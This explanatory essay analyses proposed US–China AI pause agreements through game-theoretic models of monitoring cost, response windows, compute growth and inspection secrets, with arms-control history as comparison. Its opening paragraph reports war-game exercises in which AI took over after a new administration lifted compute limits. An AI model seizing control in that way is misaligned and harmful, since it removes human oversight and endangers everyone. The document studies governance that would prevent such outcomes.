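The AI Futures Project has run about ten exercises in which players began with an informal US–China agreement to attempt something like Plan A. Kokotajlo says these went much better on average than exercises without one, though some still ended badly. In about two of them, the governments limited compute without seeing how companies used it, and researchers made little progress on safety. A new American administration then lifted the limits, and AI took over. Ten exercises are too few to show how likely that is, but neither kill switches nor foreign sites would solve the problem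 of a change of government.

Kokotajlo has also come to think that the United States should regulate its own companies first, partly because his median forecast is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, before the scenario's deal starts. One option would be to make companies use 80% of their compute to serve customers and limit research and training, which now take perhaps half, to 20%. He guesses that this would slow progress by 25–50%. It would also slow China, because Chinese developers copy many American ideas. American negotiators could then ask Beijing to match a limit that American companies were already obeying.

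## What monitoring costs do to a deal: Gan's model of a pause

Plan A would have the United States and China pause for about five years in the late 2030s, each monitoring the other for a breakout. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, asks how much monitoring such a pause needs, whether both governments would pay for it, and how long it would work. Gan combines a simulation of AI progress with a small game between two governments.

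In the simulation, a follower starts six months behind the leader. If the leader stops alone, the follower takes 12 months to catch up. The follower initially gets 81% of its progress from copying the leader, but has less left to copy as it catches up.

A leader that slows down alone can make matters worse. Gan simulates a rule that makes developers do their research with an older model, much like the wait Amodei proposed. If the follower keeps racing, the rule raises the simulated chance of a global catastrophe from 80% to 87%, because it slows the leader late on, when AI is most dangerous, and lets the follower get close.

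If both countries stop for 12 months and continue safety research, the chance of catastrophe falls to 27%. A 24-month pause lowers it to 7%. These figures assume that the first country to build AI better than any human expert can end the danger from the other's AI. If it can't, the chance of catastrophe after a 24-month pause is still 79%.

### Four payoffs

The game has four possible results for each country. A country values its survival at 1 and full control over how AI is used at 4. If both countries pause or both race, each expects half the control, so surviving is worth 3 to it. A country that races while the other pauses gets all the control, so surviving is worth 5 to it.

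| Result for one country | Chance of catastrophe | Cost | Payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breakout: it advances in secret and the rival doesn't answer | 20% | 0.8 | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2 |
| Cooperation: both pause | 10% | 0.2 | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 |
| Race: both advance | 40% | 0.8 | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0 |
| Waiting: it pauses while the rival advances | 20% | 0.2 | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so without monitoring both countries race and each get 1.0. Gan chose the payoffs to illustrate the argument and says there is no evidence for estimating how much governments value survival and control. The formulas that follow hold for any payoffs ranked in the same order, but every date depends on these specific numbers.

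### The least that deters and the most that either will pay

The payoffs are *T* for breakout, *C* for cooperation, *R* for a race and *S* for waiting. Monitoring intensity, *m*, is measured in findings per month. If *m* is 0.05, inspectors have about a 5% chance of catching a cheating country in any given month. If the response window is *w* months, the chance of catching it within the window is 1 − e^(−*mw*).

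If they catch it in time, the rival restarts its own programme and both countries race, so the cheat gets 1.0. If they don't, it gets 3.2. Cheating is no better than complying when

3.2 × e^(−*mw*) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−*mw*)) ≤ 2.5.

Rearranging gives e^(−*mw*) ≤ 1.5/2.2, so *mw* must be at least ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. Gan calls this number *ξ* (the Greek letter xi). It measures how tempting a breakout is compared with cooperation, and in general equals ln[(*T* − *R*)/(*C* − *R*)]. Deterrence therefore needs

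*m* ≥ *ξ*/*w*.

A country with half as long to respond needs twice as much monitoring.

Monitoring costs each country *η* (eta) for every unit of *m*, and it pays this at the start whether or not anyone cheats. It will sign only if cooperation minus the bill is worth at least as much as a race, so *C* − *ηm* ≥ *R*, or

*m* ≤ (*C* − *R*)/*η*.

A deal is possible only if the minimum monitoring needed for deterrence, *ξ*/*w*, is no more than the maximum both countries will accept, (*C* − *R*)/*η*. In the example, *η* is 27, so neither country will accept more than 1.5/27, or 0.0556 findings a month. With a 12-month window, deterrence needs 0.383/12, or 0.0319 findings a month. The deal can therefore start, and monitoring uses up 0.86 of the 1.5 that each country gains from cooperating.

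Monitoring at that low rate gives inspectors only a 32% chance of catching a breakout in time, and they would take 31 months on average to find one. It still deters cheating because a country that gets caught loses so much. But if a government cheated anyway, through recklessness or because it valued control more than its rival had assumed, it would have a 68% chance of succeeding. To hold that chance to 10%, the two countries would need a detection rate of about 0.19 per month. Each country's monitoring cost would then be 5.2, more than three times what it gains from the deal.

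### Why growing compute uses up the time

The two countries stop developing stronger AI during the pause but keep installing chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research speeds up with the square root of compute, so research speed doubles every year. A follower that breaks out a year into the pause starts with the same AI capabilities as one that breaks out on the first day, but does its own research twice as fast. Copying gets no faster, so the time the follower needs falls from 12 months to 8.6 instead of halving.

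| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed (findings a month) | Cost to each country | Gain left over a race |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.0319 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.0374 | 1.01 | 0.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.0445 | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.0539 | 1.46 | 0.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.0667 | 1.80 | −0.30 |

The cost of monitoring equals the whole gain of 1.5 when the window is 6.89 months (27 × 0.383/1.5). The follower's catch-up time falls to that length 18.9 months into the pause. After that, the two countries could still deter each other, but both would rather race than pay for the monitoring.

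The two countries' AI would look the same by then, with the leader exactly as far ahead as when the pause began. In Powell's account of war, one side grows visibly stronger, but here the follower gains only the ability to move faster if it cheats. A government that watched the gap in capability would miss this change. A fixed rule for inspectors could fail in the same way. A requirement to detect any breakout within a year might seem adequate at the start. Twelve months into the pause, inspectors could meet it by detecting a breakout after ten months, when the follower had already been ahead for more than a month.

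The speed of this decline depends on how fast the chips arrive. If compute doubled every three months, the deal would last only until month 10.9. If the countries also froze their stocks of chips, the window would stop shrinking. That is a good argument for Davidson's version of Plan A, which would ban new data centres at first. In the original Plan A, the world's compute roughly doubles every year from 2033 to 2040. With Gan's other numbers, growth at that pace would probably make the deal last somewhat over three years, less than the five that Plan A needs.

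Plan A's open research also has a drawback, because it helps the follower copy. In the simulation, halving the rate of copying lengthens the initial catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, so faster copying would shorten it. The two governments might therefore have less time to respond to cheating, even if they detected it sooner.

### What would move the date

| Change to the example | Last month in which both would cooperate |
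| --- | --- |
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | The deal can't start |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do equal safety research | 25.5 |
| The leader expects 55% of the control in a race | 10.8 |
| The leader expects 60% | 2.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | The deal can't start |
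| The rivals are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |

If monitoring cost half as much, the deal would last almost as long as the model can cover, which is until month 31.8. After that, a breakout would not have time to succeed before the leader restarted on schedule at month 36. At twice the cost, the countries would need a window of 13.8 months to make monitoring worthwhile, but they have only 12 on the first day.

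Each month a government takes to respond shortens the deal by about four months. If a president spent two months disputing the evidence and restarting a programme, the deal would be about eight months shorter. Verification researchers have studied this delay less than they have studied how to find chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of methods for verifying and enforcing AI agreements, ends its analysis at detection and leaves open what response would deter a violation.

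Safety research helps by making cooperation more valuable. Gan supposes that the follower promises to match the leader's safety research while the pause holds. In the simulation, this cuts the risk of a 36-month pause by about a third, from 2.3% to 1.6%. The same cut in the game lowers the chance of catastrophe under cooperation from 10% to 6.8%, which raises the payoff from 2.5 to 2.6. A breakout becomes less tempting and both countries will accept more monitoring, so a window of 5.4 months is enough. Someone would have to check the safety research too, but the promise is worth adding as long as the checks add less than 27% to the cost of monitoring.

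A follower that closes the gap in compute leaves the leader much less time. If it had as much compute as the leader but was still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, which is more than either country would buy, though they could just afford it if monitoring were half the price.

If the two countries are level, a breakout puts the cheat ahead at once, and no amount of monitoring could catch it first. Whether a deal is possible then depends on how long a lead must be to be decisive. If six months is enough, a deal cannot start. If a country needs a 12-month lead, the pause can last until month 12.4, and if it needs 18 months, until month 22.8. This should worry American supporters of a deal who plan to wait, since Rhodium Group's figures suggest that China's compute could be a much larger fraction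 of America's by 2030 if its chip factories expand quickly.

Unequal prospects in a race shorten the deal because the country with less to gain is more tempted to cheat and will pay less for monitoring. If the follower expects only 45% of the control, a race is worth 0.88 to it and cooperation 2.32, but an unanswered breakout is still worth 3.2. If it expects 55% instead, the deal lasts until month 25.7. Terms that favour the weaker side could therefore make a pause last longer, and the stronger side might accept them more readily than higher spending on inspectors.

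Gan derives the follower's catch-up time from the simulation but assumes that a breakout by the leader would take 12 months to become decisive. If the breakout time also shrank as compute grew, the deal would end at month 12.4 instead of 18.9.

### When nobody would restart

Monitoring deters cheating only if the country that kept its word would restart development after catching a cheat. In the example it would, because a race is worth 1.0 to it and waiting only 0.6. But a race is worth less as the danger rises, and if the chance of catastrophe in a race were above 53% instead of 40%, waiting would be better. The cheat would know this, and no amount of monitoring would deter it. Davidson raised much the same objection to Plan A, that a country might not destroy the data centres when the time came.

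The simulation is well past that point, since a simulated race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. When Gan puts the simulated risks into the game, the leader would not restart at first. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a later race less deadly, and the threat to restart becomes believable after 6.1 months. Monitoring becomes too expensive at month 10.4, so the agreement works only between those two dates, for about four months.

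In a milder version of the simulation, a race carries a 28% chance of catastrophe. Each country would then restart without hesitation, but it gains so little by pausing that it would pay for enough monitoring only for the first few days. A deal enforced this way works only if countries fear a race enough to pay to avoid it, but not so much that none would resume it.

### Racing is still possible

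Even when every condition holds, both countries might race. If a country expects its rival to advance, pausing gives it a payoff between 0.6 and 1.0, depending on whether it finds out about the advance in time, while racing gives it 1.0. So expecting a race is enough to cause one, even after both governments have signed and paid. The Center for American Progress, an American think tank, quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reasoning this way in September 2026: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

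The game also simplifies a real pause in ways that could shift the date in either direction. It covers the decisions at a single review, with no chance to renegotiate, and inspectors never raise a false alarm. Repeated dealings might make cooperation easier, while false alarms would make it harder.

A more serious doubt is whether a breakout would be decisive. In the game, the follower wins once it passes the paused leader. But in the simulation, a leader that waited out the whole 36 months and then restarted would still be first to reach AI better than any human expert, at month 39.6. A breakout is therefore decisive only if the follower can do something important with a temporary lead, such as disabling the leader's data centres. Otherwise, the response window matters much less than it does in the model.

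### Secrets that inspectors take home

Gan's model includes the resources spent on monitoring but not the information it reveals. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the real obstacle to arms control is the secrets inspectors learn. They consider the budget for inspections usually negligible compared with the cost of an arms race.

The model has one state that might arm and another that watches it. If the watcher can see enough with its own spies and satellites, the two can make a deal without inspections. Otherwise the first state has to allow inspections that reveal enough that it would probably get caught cheating, but not so much that the watcher would rather use what it has learned than keep the deal. If deterrence needs a 60% chance of detection, but any inspection that gave more than a 40% chance would also reveal how to defeat the first state's defences,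 then no level of inspection is acceptable to both.

Coe and Vaynman prove that without this conflict the two states could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, because the inspected state could open up further until cheating was no longer worthwhile. Their result depends on inspections being cheap, but in Gan's model even harmless inspections can cost more than the deal is worth.

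In Gan's model, once the watcher has paid for monitoring, cooperation is worth 2.5 to it and an open race is worth 1.0. If it learned enough from inspections to raise the value of a race above 2.5, it would leave the deal and start one.

### Palaces, warships and missiles

Iraq is the most striking of Coe and Vaynman's cases. It had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the Special Security Office, which both hid the weapons programmes and protected Saddam. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether accepting the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Senior American officials took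 his resistance as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

Other scholars have argued that no inspection could have proved that Iraq had nothing. Coe and Vaynman reply that inspectors could have watched every possible site at a modest cost, as American investigators did after the invasion. But those investigators worked after Iraq's government had fallen, which weakens the comparison. Still, the recordings are good evidence that Saddam kept inspectors out because he feared exposure, and not only because he wanted to hide weapons.

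The same argument explains why the naval powers limited large warships in 1922 but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies could count them without inspections. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military production, and a country with conscription could expand its army quickly. Checking limits on armies or air forces would have required inspectors, as the Allies had used in defeated Germany.

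Britain refused such inspections in the early 1930s because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low. It had promised to help defend France, and ministers feared that the French would stop believing the promise if they saw what one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". The Americans worried that Japan would learn how weak their defences in the Philippines were. An AI company with disappointing results might resist inspection for a similar reason, since it would reveal those results to investors and allies as well as to rivals.

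During the Cold War, the superpowers failed to agree on a freeze in 1964 but limited their long-range missiles a few years later, once satellites could count silos. Mobile intermediate-range missiles were harder to see. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", the Soviet Union refused, and American officials then realised they couldn't accept Soviet inspectors on those terms either. The 1987 treaty gave inspectors much narrower access. At one factory, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others.

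The three arms races account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, which Coe and Vaynman offer as a sign that the problem is common. But that figure measures the size of the cases, not how much of the spending a safer kind of inspection would have prevented. The missile treaty is better evidence, because the same two governments rejected one kind of inspection and accepted another that exposed less. The Soviet leadership had also changed, however, and had come to see its generals' objections as a cover for waste and incompetence.

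Companies can have the same fear. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recounts that American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s because they might lose trade secrets. An AI data centre holds both kinds of secret, and its owner could lobby against a treaty that its government was willing to sign.

### Adding exposure to the bill

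To see how exposure would change Gan's result, suppose that inspections reveal secrets worth *x* to each country, on top of the cost of monitoring. Each country will then sign only if *ηm* + *x* is at most 1.5. The values of *x* below are invented.

| Value of the secrets exposed | Shortest workable window (months) | Last month of cooperation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 6.9 | 18.9 |
| 0.3 | 8.6 | About 12 |
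| 0.5 | 10.3 | About 6 |
| 0.7 | 12.9 | The deal can't start |

On the first day, each country gains 0.64 from the deal after subtracting monitoring costs, so a country would refuse the deal if monitoring exposed secrets worth more than that. At month 18 the gain is only 0.04, so almost any exposure of secrets would end the pause.

The loss may also fall mainly on one side. Coe and Vaynman expect a closed society to lose more from inspections than an open one, where journalists have already published much of what inspectors would see. Suppose exposure lowers China's payoff by 0.8 and doesn't affect the United States. China would be 0.16 worse off than in a race and would refuse the deal. The United States would still gain 0.64, so a side payment between 0.16 and 0.64 would leave both better off. If exposure lowered China's payoff by 1.3, the loss would exceed the two countries' combined gain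 of 1.28, and no side payment could leave both better off.

Cheaper monitoring may not help as much as Gan's table suggests. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that technologies such as small satellites and AI can make it easier both to check an agreement and to spy under cover of it. If a new method halved the cost of monitoring but exposed secrets worth 0.75, the deal would still end at month 18.9.

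Negotiators therefore want methods that reveal only whether a country is complying. Coe and Vaynman suggest giving access to a third party that reports nothing else. Both sides must trust it to be impartial and to keep out spies, which the inspectors in Iraq failed to do. Hardware might replace the third party. For example, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* describes network taps that fingerprint a data centre's traffic.

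Rivals may not trust the same chip designer, either. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest passing everything through two security processors, one made by each side, and locking the device if their results differ. Both sides would still have to trust the case that holds the processors, or build one case inside another.

These methods cannot yet remove the problem. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites earlier work which found that detailed checks on a data centre's jobs still required someone to look at the customer's code or data.

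### If checking only has to reassure

The analysis so far assumes that each government would like to cheat if it could get away with it. Katzke and Futerman (2024) dispute this in *The Manhattan Trap*. They argue that anyone who wants to race must believe that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. But a country about to gain that advantage might provoke an attack from a nuclear-armed rival. If it lost control of the system, it would face something stronger than its own army. If it kept control, the few people in charge could overpower their country's democracy. They conclude that a government which believes in the advantage should prefer that nobody builds superintelligence, which makes the race a trust dilemma.

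In that case, inspectors only have to make each government confident enough that the other is holding back. They don't have to make cheating unprofitable. In one of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it doesn't, it sees a 20% chance that China will build it, with equally bad results, so the United States builds. Inspections that brought the 20% below 10% would reverse the decision, even if they left considerable doubt.

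With the paper's illustrative payoffs, a country needs even less confidence that its rival will hold back. Each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Read in the usual way, the paper's table swaps the last two figures, which would make holding back best whatever the rival did.) If the rival holds back with probability *q*, the expected payoff is 10*q* for holding back and 1 + *q* for racing. Holding back is better when *q* is above one-ninth, or about 11%.

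The threshold is that low because the example makes joint restraint ten times as valuable as a race. Gan's payoffs also become a trust dilemma if a lone breakout is more dangerous than the example assumes. If the chance of catastrophe is 34% instead of 20%, breaking out is worth no more than cooperating. But at 40%, a country still needs to be two-thirds sure that its rival will cooperate before it pauses. Reassurance is easier to provide than deterrence only if governments see a large enough difference between the two outcomes.

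The two papers disagree mainly about whether they do, and a later model shows how much depends on the answer. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and compare the harm of losing control with the benefit of winning safely. The paper's formulas give three outcomes for two evenly matched countries that are fairly sure superintelligence is possible and expect the winner to take everything. If the harm is less than 1.6 times the benefit, each races whatever the other does. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in a trust dilemma. Above 8.9 times, each would stop even if the other carried on.

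### Keeping AI sites away from military ones

Katzke and Futerman also expect inspections of superintelligence projects to expose less than Coe and Vaynman's argument might suggest. They accept that controlling AI in general would probably fail, because armies and businesses use the same systems everywhere. But a project to build superintelligence would need the largest data centres, and until it succeeded, nothing else in the economy would depend on it. A country could train such systems away from the computers its armed forces use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) likewise recommends building AI data centres away from other data centres and from sensitive military sites.

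The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran relied on a similar separation. Coe and Vaynman point out that it provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. In the example above, if separate sites reduced the value of the exposed secrets from 0.5 to 0.1, the pause could last until about month 17 instead of month 6. Governments would have to plan for separate sites before building the data centres, since moving a large one afterwards would be very expensive.

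Katzke and Futerman admit that their case weakens if developers learn to train such systems across many sites or with much less compute. Inspectors would then need access to many more buildings, including some military ones. Exempting those would protect military secrets but also give a government planning a breakout an obvious place to put its chips.
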